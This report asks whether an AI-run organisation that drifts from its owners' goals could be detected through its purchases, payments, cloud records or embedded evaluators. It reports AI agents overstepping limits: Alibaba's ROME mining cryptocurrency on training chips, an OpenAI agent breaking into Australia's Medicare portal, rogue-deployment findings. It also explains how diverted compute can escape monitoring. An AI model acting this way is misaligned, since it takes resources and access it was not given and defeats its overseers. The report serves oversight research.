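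Those 76 orders led to only 13 banks, three of which served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The researchers did not know each programme's sales and weighted it by the volume of its spam, so the 95 percent figure measures advertising. They also assumed that a programme used the same bank at all its sites, which their purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

| What a spam shop needs | Largest supplier's share | Replacing it |
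|---|---|---|
| Web address | Almost 40 percent (a Russian registrar) | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web server | Just over 10 percent (a Romanian company) | From about $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60 percent (an Azerbaijani bank) | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

Web addresses were fairly concentrated too, but a shop could replace one in minutes, whereas Levchenko and colleagues found no payment middleman who could provide a working account in under five days. They kept ordering for four months after the main study and saw only one new bank appear, although many programmes changed banks. They therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks on a blacklist. A few undercover purchases could update the list faster than a shop could find another bank.

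### Complaints to the card networks

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A software company would buy a pirated copy of its own product and send the evidence to Visa. Visa would then identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act or risk a fine. The shop usually lost its account within 30 days. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months, so a large programme that lost its account could also lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

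*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect by placing 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, with 40 programmes over two years. The study recorded what happened after each account stopped working, and compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that had not.

| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
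| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Never succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mainly drove programmes to other banks, since the share of cases with no further successful purchase was almost the same with a complaint as without one. Software sellers were hit harder, and purchases never succeeded again in 6 of their 16 cases with a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. These numbers are small, but messages on Russian-language forums support them, including one announcing that all the pirated-software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to the software company's persistence in pursuing every new account. Complaints against drug sellers were less consistent, and most of those sellers survived.

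The surviving sellers adapted. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, so it no longer had grounds to complain. Some drug sellers demanded a scan of the customer's driving licence to keep out undercover buyers. One marketer said only about 10 percent of his orders were now going through.

Sellers also began to lie about what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of shop, and in 2010 close to 90 percent of the drug sellers' payments had the right one. After Visa classed the right codes as high-risk, drug sellers often used the codes for grocers or cosmetics shops instead, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent of the payments had a wrong code. The code is the part of a card payment that best indicates its purpose, and it stopped being reliable once using the right one put sellers at a disadvantage.

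Later research on services that flood websites with traffic for a fee also suggests that payments are a better chokepoint than web addresses. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against the services' payment accounts could limit them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that when police seized the services' web addresses, visits to the seized sites fell by 80 to 90 percent, but replacement sites soon drew about 5,000 visits a day. A second round of seizures cut traffic to the replacements by 70 percent, but traffic recovered after two weeks.

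### MaxiDed's accounts

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that knowingly rents servers to people who will misuse them. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of records from MaxiDed's seized database.

MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants rented servers from legitimate hosting companies and offered them on its website, and MaxiDed took 20 percent of each sale. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, fifteen of which supplied half the servers sold for abuse. Losing those fifteen would not have stopped the business for long, because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives.

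The researchers checked 22 reputable suppliers' public records for a sample of the servers' internet addresses. Only 24 percent of the entries showed that the supplier had passed the address on to another company, and none named MaxiDed.

MaxiDed offered 23 ways to pay, three of which no customer ever used. WebMoney, an online payment service, brought in $1.49 million of the $3.4 million total, and bitcoin $1.32 million. MaxiDed began having trouble using PayPal in 2015 and dropped it in early 2018, soon after adding eight more cryptocurrencies. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that WebMoney would have been a workable chokepoint in the early years but that cryptocurrency had largely closed off this option. They cite a 2017 study of an attack-for-hire service that earned less after losing its regulated payment channel but stayed profitable by switching to cryptocurrency.

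Two merchants offered 89 percent of the servers that allowed abuse, so they were a chokepoint too, but nobody outside the MaxiDed platform could have identified them. The researchers thought the best remaining options were to shut down the whole platform or raise its costs, since it had made only about $280,000 in profit in seven years.

MaxiDed's outgoing payments may be more relevant to an organisation that mainly buys. Customers could pay in bitcoin, but MaxiDed paid its merchants only through WebMoney and another payment service, Epayments, and its own suppliers through WebMoney and PayPal. These payments came to about $3.1 million. Sellers choose which payment methods to accept, so a buyer with plenty of bitcoin may still need an ordinary payment company to rent a server.

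### Sanctions on hosting companies

A government can also forbid people to do business with a host. On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a bulletproof host based in Russia. According to the security company Silent Push, Aeza's internet addresses began moving on 20 July to a network run by Hypercore, a company that had received its network number ten days earlier. In November the Treasury called Hypercore a front for Aeza, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). The EU had not sanctioned Aeza, so the company could continue operating in Europe, according to the investigative outlet VSquare.

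On 8 May 2025, a news report said that the EU was about to sanction the owners of Stark Industries, a hosting company linked to Russian cyberattacks. By 16 May, four days before the sanctions took effect, the owners had transferred the company's network number to a new company. On 29 May, the business announced a new brand under a Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to webhosting.today (2026).

Nobody has published how many customers left either host. Many may not have needed to do anything, because a server can keep its internet address when another network takes over the address. Some attackers evidently used Stark's successor, WorkTitans. Investigators found that WorkTitans and a related company, MIRhosting, were the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in 2025, according to a summary of Krebs on Security's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for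 Aiding Cyberattacks*. On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch officers arrested the two companies' co-owners and seized more than 800 servers.

Outsiders could follow these moves because anyone can look up which network carries an internet address, but no public register shows who pays a host. A leak of internal files exposed the customers of Media Land, another Russian host, according to Cybersecurity Help's *One of largest bulletproof web hosting providers Media Land got its internal data leaked*.

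### How banks look for suspicious payments

When a company opens a bank account, the bank runs know-your-customer checks, compares the names of the directors and main owners with sanctions lists, and asks what payments to expect. From then on, software looks for payments that don't fit, such as money that leaves as soon as it arrives or transfers from 30 countries to a local bakery.

An analyst reviews each alert. If the payments still look suspicious, the bank sends a confidential report to a government agency, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

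FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, but few lead to any action that the bank hears about. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry. If that rate held for all 640,000, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that European authorities investigated only about 10 percent of reports further.

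The American figure probably understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, and the banks' lobby group wants lighter reporting duties, which gives it a reason to play down the reports' value. But however useful the reports are, banks are looking for signs of money laundering, fraud, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. An AI company's monthly payments to a cloud provider are unlikely to prompt a report, because they match what the company told the bank it would do.

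### What public blockchains show

Unlike most payments, cryptocurrency transfers on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's are visible to outsiders. Anyone can see the amount and time of each transfer and the addresses of the sending and receiving wallets, but the record doesn't include who owns the wallets or what the money bought. Analysts can sometimes identify an owner by making a test purchase or by tracing the money to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually checks its customers' identities.

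When the Treasury sanctioned Aeza, it listed one of the company's wallets. Analysts quoted by The Hacker News (2025) concluded that the wallet received money from a payment processor, sent it on to exchanges and occasionally took payments directly from customers. An outsider would rarely learn as much about a bank account. But identifying the customers who had paid through the processor would require the processor's own records.

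Payment processors can become chokepoints. In December 2024, Krebs on Security reported that one firm registered in Canada was handling payments for dozens of Russian cryptocurrency exchanges.

Some tools hide the payment trail. Tornado Cash, for example, pools deposits of equal size from many users, which makes it hard to match a withdrawal to a deposit. The United States sanctioned it in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that use fell sharply after the sanctions and did not recover when they were lifted, and attributes much of the fall to users' fear for their reputations.

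Sanctions on other cryptocurrency users have had mixed results. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) found that entities sanctioned over Russia had moved almost $40 million in 553 transactions before the sanctions and only $162 in four afterwards. Another group made 305 transactions worth about $3 million after being sanctioned. These figures cover only known wallets, so an entity that opened new ones would appear to have stopped.

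Stablecoins give the company that issues them more control. A stablecoin is a token that the issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer generally checks the identity of customers who buy tokens from it or cash them in. In between, the tokens can pass through many private wallets without the issuer learning who owns them, though it can still freeze the tokens in any wallet.

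*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counted more than $1.5 billion in frozen stablecoins, about $1.4 billion of it in USDT, Tether's token. More than 94 percent of the freezes had no matching public sanctions decision by the US government, so an outsider can see that an issuer has frozen a wallet, but often not why. Many of the wallets were empty or nearly empty when they were frozen, which suggests that some owners had already moved their money.

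### Payments made by AI agents

In 2025, payment companies began building systems for AI agents that buy things. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a digital token linked to a customer's card, so the bank that issued the card knows whose money the agent is spending.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a record of the customer's instructions. A company might use a digital key to sign an instruction for an AI agent to rent 16 H100s for a week for no more than $6,000. When the agent finds an offer, the seller and the payment company can check that the purchase matches the instruction. The signed instruction gives more detail than an ordinary card payment about what the agent may buy, but it doesn't state what the chips are for. It also comes from the buyer's side, like an end-user statement. If the company has let its AI systems hold the key, the signature proves only that one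 piece of software authorised another.

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an AI agent buy from a website without opening an account or giving a name. The website answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a stablecoin transfer, and the website delivers the data or service. The seller may learn only a wallet address. This suits small purchases such as a single web page, but a seller of 10,000 chips would presumably still want a contract.

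### What one company's bank would know

In a typical month, the AI-run company in Texas might pay a cloud provider, a model developer, a freelance platform and an electricity utility. Its bank would see all four payments, while each supplier would see only the payment it received. This is the best argument for watching payments, but it is weaker if the company uses several banks.

The bank would know less than the suppliers about each purchase, so two companies with opposite aims could have identical bank statements. The bank would see a transfer to the cloud provider but none of the usage data behind the bill, and one payment to the freelance platform but not the 500 people who did the work.

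The bank's power to stop the company is much greater. Closing the account could interrupt the company's payments for chips, software and labour at once, and other banks might be wary of taking on a customer that a competitor had dropped. But somebody would first have to give the bank a reason to close it. The software company that complained to Visa already had a pirated copy of its product, but nobody could make an undercover purchase to show that the Texas company's AI systems had drifted. If the company sold something to the public, a test purchase might identify its acquiring bank, but it would not show what the company itself was buying.

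Most outsiders can't see bank records or a model provider's logs unless somebody leaks them. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published findings from more than 2,100 reports that banks had sent to FinCEN, and the FinCEN official who leaked the reports went to prison.

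## Would an AI-run organisation stand out if everything it bought were legal?

Nearly every buyer that investigators have exposed had broken a law or a company's rules. Visa could act against spam shops because they sold pirated software, and Anthropic banned the accounts that copied Claude because they violated its terms. The FBI searched laptop farms because the workers behind them were using stolen identities. These investigators knew what a violation looked like, so they could recognise one in the records.

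An AI-run organisation that has drifted from its owners' goals may commit no violation. In a hypothetical American company called Renter, AI systems run an online bookkeeping service. Over some months, they start to favour the growth of their own operation over the profits the owners want, and they spend more and more of the company's income on compute. Renter buys everything under its registered name and pays on time.

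Investigators of weapons programmes normally look for a forbidden item, such as an inverter the buyer has no licence for, or a mismatch between what the buyer declared and what an inspector finds. They would find neither at Renter. Any American company may rent chips, subscribe to a model or hire freelancers. Renter has not had to declare what the chips are for, so its use of them cannot contradict a declaration.

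Like the AI-run company in Texas, Renter would pass any identity check. It has no reason to falsify anything, whereas Khan's network relied on false end-user certificates, which an investigator can expose by visiting the listed address.

An outsider could still look for purchases that don't fit a company's business. A bookkeeping company that rents far more compute than its number of clients would suggest is at least unusual, and an outsider could test for that mismatch. How useful the test was would depend heavily on how many companies it had to cover.

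### The same test in two markets

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of bad buyers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. An investigator who gets a list of flagged customers wants to know what share of them are really bad:

Share of flagged customers who are bad = bad buyers flagged ÷ (bad buyers flagged + others flagged)

The investigator applies the test to buyers of a specialised metal and then to customers of cloud providers. Each market has ten bad buyers.

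| | Specialised metal | Cloud compute |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad buyers | 10 | 10 |
| Bad buyers flagged (90%) | 9 | 9 |
| Others flagged (1%) | About 5 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flagged customers who are bad | About 65% | About 0.09% |

The test is equally accurate in both markets and catches nine bad buyers in each. In the metal market it flags 14 names in total, and an investigator can visit them all in a few weeks. In the cloud market it flags about 10,000, of which only about 1 in 1,100 is a bad buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, checking everyone on the cloud list would take more than five years, while checking all 500 metal customers without using the test would take a few months.

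The test would be as informative in the cloud market as in the metal market only if it wrongly flagged no more than about five honest customers in a million, a rate some 2,000 times lower. Nobody has a test for drift known to be as good as the invented one, and nobody knows how many cloud customers have drifted. The number may be zero, in which case every flag would be a mistake.

Combining several tests can single out the bad buyers only if each test makes its mistakes independently. In that case, giving the 10,000 flagged customers a second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 bad buyers and 100 others. A third test would leave about 7 bad buyers and 1 other, which is better than the result for the metal. But an honest start-up that has just won a big contract will rent more chips, make more API requests and hire more people in the same month, so tests based on compute, API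 use and hiring would probably all flag it.

A regulator could also test fewer customers, such as only the largest. Suppose 2,000 of the million customers rent large amounts of compute. If all ten bad buyers are among them, about 31 percent of the flags will be correct. If only two are, about 8 percent will be correct, and the other eight bad buyers will not be tested.

Monitoring a specialised product avoids that trade-off. Few companies need high-frequency inverters, so the group of buyers is small, and someone who needs them can't leave that group by placing smaller orders. A chokepoint is informative largely because so few buyers pass through it. Cloud compute also comes from a few large companies, but those companies have enormous numbers of honest customers.

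### A builder and a renter

Suppose a company called Renter rents 500 H100s, buys API access to a leading model and hires 40 contractors through a freelance platform. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the chips cost about $13 million a year. Suppose another company, Builder, builds its own data center for 50,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site needs 70 MW, and at $30 billion per gigawatt, it costs about $2.1 billion.

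| Record | Builder | Renter | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cleared land, then cooling units and generators | Nothing new | Anyone who can pay for sharp images |
| Building and air permits | Usually several | None | Anyone, where local government publishes them |
| Request for grid power | 70 MW | None | The utility, and the public if someone discloses it |
| Order for chips | 50,000 chips, with a delivery address | None | The server maker |
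| Notice of a loan secured on the chips | Likely, if Builder borrows | None | Anyone |
| Chip-hours and network traffic | In Builder's own logs | 500 chips, hour by hour | The cloud provider, for Renter |
| Text sent to a model | None, if Builder runs its own models | Everything Renter sends, for as long as it is kept | The model developer |
| Job adverts and messages | Probably few | Work for 40 contractors | The platform, and the contractors for their own jobs |
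| Payments | Very large | Modest | Each company's bank |

A journalist could learn a good deal about Builder from the images, the permits and the loan notice. She would find almost nothing about Renter's purchases, except perhaps some job adverts and its total spending on the platform. A regulator with legal grounds could demand nearly everything in the table, and would probably learn more about Renter's aims than about Builder's, because Renter's requests to the model might describe them. But nothing Renter has done would give the regulator those grounds.

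Renter's 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, roughly two-thirds of the 12 million at which the US rental rule begins. That rule also does not apply to American customers. A model the size of DeepSeek's R1 needs 16 H100s, so Renter could still run 31 copies at once, each handling many conversations at the same time.

Builder is much easier to notice than Renter, but noticing it would not show whether it has drifted. An honest AI company would build the same site, apply for the same permits and truthfully tell an inspector that the chips were for training and running AI models. Builder's size does help a regulator in another way, because few enough companies build 70 MW sites that a government could question all of them in detail, as it could with the buyers of the specialised metal. Renter is one of a very large number of companies that rent some chips and use a model.

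A drifted organisation might follow Renter's path without intending to hide, because renting is quicker than building and needs far less money upfront. Honest companies rent for the same reasons.

### Evidence that agents acquire resources

The story of Renter assumes that AI systems might seek more compute and would be able to get it. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, an early set of tests of whether they could get it. RepliBench divided the job of an AI agent copying and supporting itself into separate skills, such as obtaining money and computers. Models at the time managed many of these but struggled with others, including passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

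Those models are long out of date, but the result about identity checks is still useful because an AI-run company would not face that obstacle. An agent that escapes from a laboratory has to invent a customer that the cloud provider will approve, whereas Renter's agents already have a registered company, a bank account and human directors who can show their passports.

A later study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents inside the companies that develop them could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust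 against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected that agents would be able to make them substantially more robust within months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives acquiring more compute as an example of what such agents might pursue. It also states that the models had the means, motive and opportunity, whereas METR claimed only that they plausibly did. The summary reports that David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from the inside, found several weaknesses in its monitoring but also found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. Models have improved a great deal since March, so these findings probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

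This makes the idea of an AI-run company drifting and starting to accumulate resources less far-fetched than it was in 2025, but doesn't show that it has happened.

### Mining on Alibaba's servers

The clearest public example of an agent taking resources for an unauthorised purpose involved no purchase. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model designed to carry out tasks by writing and running code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

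The team first assumed the cause was a break-in or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. No prompt had asked for either, and the tasks did not require them.

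*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to the agent's trial-and-error learning and describes it as a side effect of autonomous tool use. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have had a settled wish for money. The agent's motive makes little difference to an investigator who studies purchases, because there was no suspicious purchase to find. Alibaba had already acquired the chips for a legitimate purpose and installed them at the right address. An end-use officer could have counted every chip and given the site a favourable rating.

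An AI-run organisation could do the same on a larger scale. It would already have chips, staff and a budget, and could redirect them towards a new aim without placing a new order. If Renter's AI systems moved 200 of its 500 chips from bookkeeping to a project of their own, the cloud provider would send the same invoice as the month before.

Nuclear inspectors can detect some diversion of this kind by weighing and counting the material at a declared site to see whether any is missing. Chip time leaves no material to measure, so the only evidence of its diversion is in logs, which may be controlled by whoever runs the chips.

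The alerts at Alibaba came from network monitoring, which suggests that watching network traffic would work better than watching purchases. If a company rents its computers, the firewall may belong to the cloud provider, so an outsider would see the alerts. But cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to recognise because the miner has to exchange distinctive traffic with other computers. Agents that used spare chips to run more copies of themselves might produce no outside traffic, or only the kind that a busy AI company normally generates.

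The Alibaba example also bears on whether a drifted organisation would stay within the law. The agent was clumsy and set off alarms, and an agent like that will sooner or later commit a violation that investigators can use. It would be rash to assume that every agent is this clumsy, because the public hears about the ones that set off alarms, and a careful agent would be missing from the record.

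### What continuous records add

One argument for digital detection is that a cloud provider measures a rental for as long as it lasts. If Renter's behaviour changes in March, the provider's measurements change too, and an investigator who becomes suspicious in June can use them to find the date.

Late discovery also does less harm when the compute is rented, because a provider that finds a problem after six months can still suspend the account. To stop Builder, a government would have to seize its chips or cut off its power.

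Measuring customers continuously makes a provider more likely to catch one that has drifted, but also more likely to flag an honest one by mistake. If a provider ran the invented test every month, and its mistakes in one month were independent of those in the next, it would wrongly flag about 11 percent of honest customers within a year, or about 114,000 in a million. A provider could reduce the number by comparing each customer with its own past, so that it no longer flags a company that has always been odd. The remaining flags would tend to fall on companies that were changing quickly, including honest ones that were growing.

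Ending a rental also would not necessarily stop the renter, which could open an account elsewhere the same day. Unless the first provider told the others why it had ended the rental, they would see a lawful company with a good payment record. To keep one copy of an open-weight model running, the renter would need to replace only 16 of the 500 chips it had lost.

### Declaring a planned use

Weapons inspectors can spot a mismatch between what buyers declare and what they buy because buyers have to make declarations. A government could allow the same check for compute by asking large customers to say in advance how much they expect to use and what for. Growth in spending that their stated plans did not explain would then count as a mismatch.

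Suppose Renter declares that it will use 500 H100s all year, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, to run existing models for the 20,000 bookkeeping clients it expects to have. At the end of the year Renter has 20,000 clients, as expected, but the provider has measured 9 million chip-hours. This discrepancy of 4.6 million chip-hours resembles the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia's staff could count. The chip-hour discrepancy would be more reliable in one respect, because the provider's own equipment measured the usage.

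The buyer would write the declaration, a weakness it would share with the end-user statement. If AI systems wrote it, they could leave plenty of room for growth. Honest companies would miss their forecasts too, and a regulator that let them revise their plans every month would soon have no mismatches to investigate. A company that used several providers would look like a small customer to each unless somebody added up the totals. If Renter redirected chips it had already declared to another use, its chip-hours would still match the plan exactly.

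A duty to declare would still change two things. If the law punished false declarations, a mismatch between a company's plan and its purchases would give a regulator grounds to ask for records it has no right to see today. Renter's purchases are beyond suspicion partly because no rule covers them. The law could also require a human director to sign the plan and explain any large departure from it. That director might be the first person in months to ask why a bookkeeping company needed so many chips and, unlike an outsider, could demand to see its internal records.

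Declarations about compute would reveal little about aims, which are harder to state in a form that anyone can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI developers before the science can support them. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model can score well on an alignment test because it was trained to do well on that test. An inspector can compare centrifuge parts with a specification, but there is no agreed specification yet for detecting drift in an AI system's aims.

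### Inspectors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026 some AI developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices, the industry's closest counterpart to an end-use check. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, and it gave compute as an example of commercially sensitive information. So Anthropic regards as confidential some of the records that an outsider studying its resources would want.

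Six METR researchers have laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to a Ukrainian report by Syzov (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

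In November OpenAI announced a similar programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods meant to control them, including when OpenAI uses the models internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. These assessments concern the models' behaviour, which is much more relevant to the question of drift than an invoice is.

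Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. That would be a declared-use check for AI systems, although Cotra's objection applies until developers make claims precise enough to falsify.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that evaluators have to work inside the company. It says that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model. Apollo Research does this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but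 the argument fits what happened at Alibaba, where nobody could have found the mining by testing the finished ROME model or reading the company's invoices.

The first arrangements let assessors do considerably less than a bank examiner can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors at OpenAI had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

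These restrictions matter because earlier cases often depended on a person raising suspicions. An employee who has noticed something odd may not want her employer involved when she discusses it.

The public also does not see everything evaluators learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

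METR's pilot in the spring gave companies even more control. METR acknowledges that any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. By contrast, a company that ignores an end-use check at least gets an "unverified" rating. METR also says that it depends on good relations with the companies, whereas a bank examiner does not need a bank's goodwill to be let in again. METR says this dependence influenced how hard it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, as many careful evaluators would have done.

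Despite these faults, inspectors are more useful than any purchase record for detecting a lawful buyer. They can look at what the AI systems are doing without first finding a broken rule. Inspection is practical because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Those companies also use AI heavily in their own research and may be among the first to become AI-run.

Renter would get no such visit, because it is a bookkeeping company that uses somebody else's model, and sending six people to every company like it would be absurd. An inspector at the model's developer might find that the model tends to accumulate resources. That would be a reason to worry about all of the developer's customers, but the inspector would not learn which of them had begun doing so.

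### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how slowly information can travel even when the company involved has the logs. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

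| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
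| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It took about four weeks to tell the Australians, then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

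This should have been easier to detect than Renter's purchases. The access was unauthorised, it involved a government's own server, and the agent created a small test file there. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions from the first day, but nobody there noticed the access for up to 54 days. Services Australia began its investigation only after it saw the email.

Inspectors inside OpenAI might not have shortened those 54 days by much, because they would have had to search the same billions of runs. They could have helped more during the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach but the Australian government did not. An assessor who heard about it on 12 August could have pressed OpenAI to report it, if someone at the company had been allowed to tell her.
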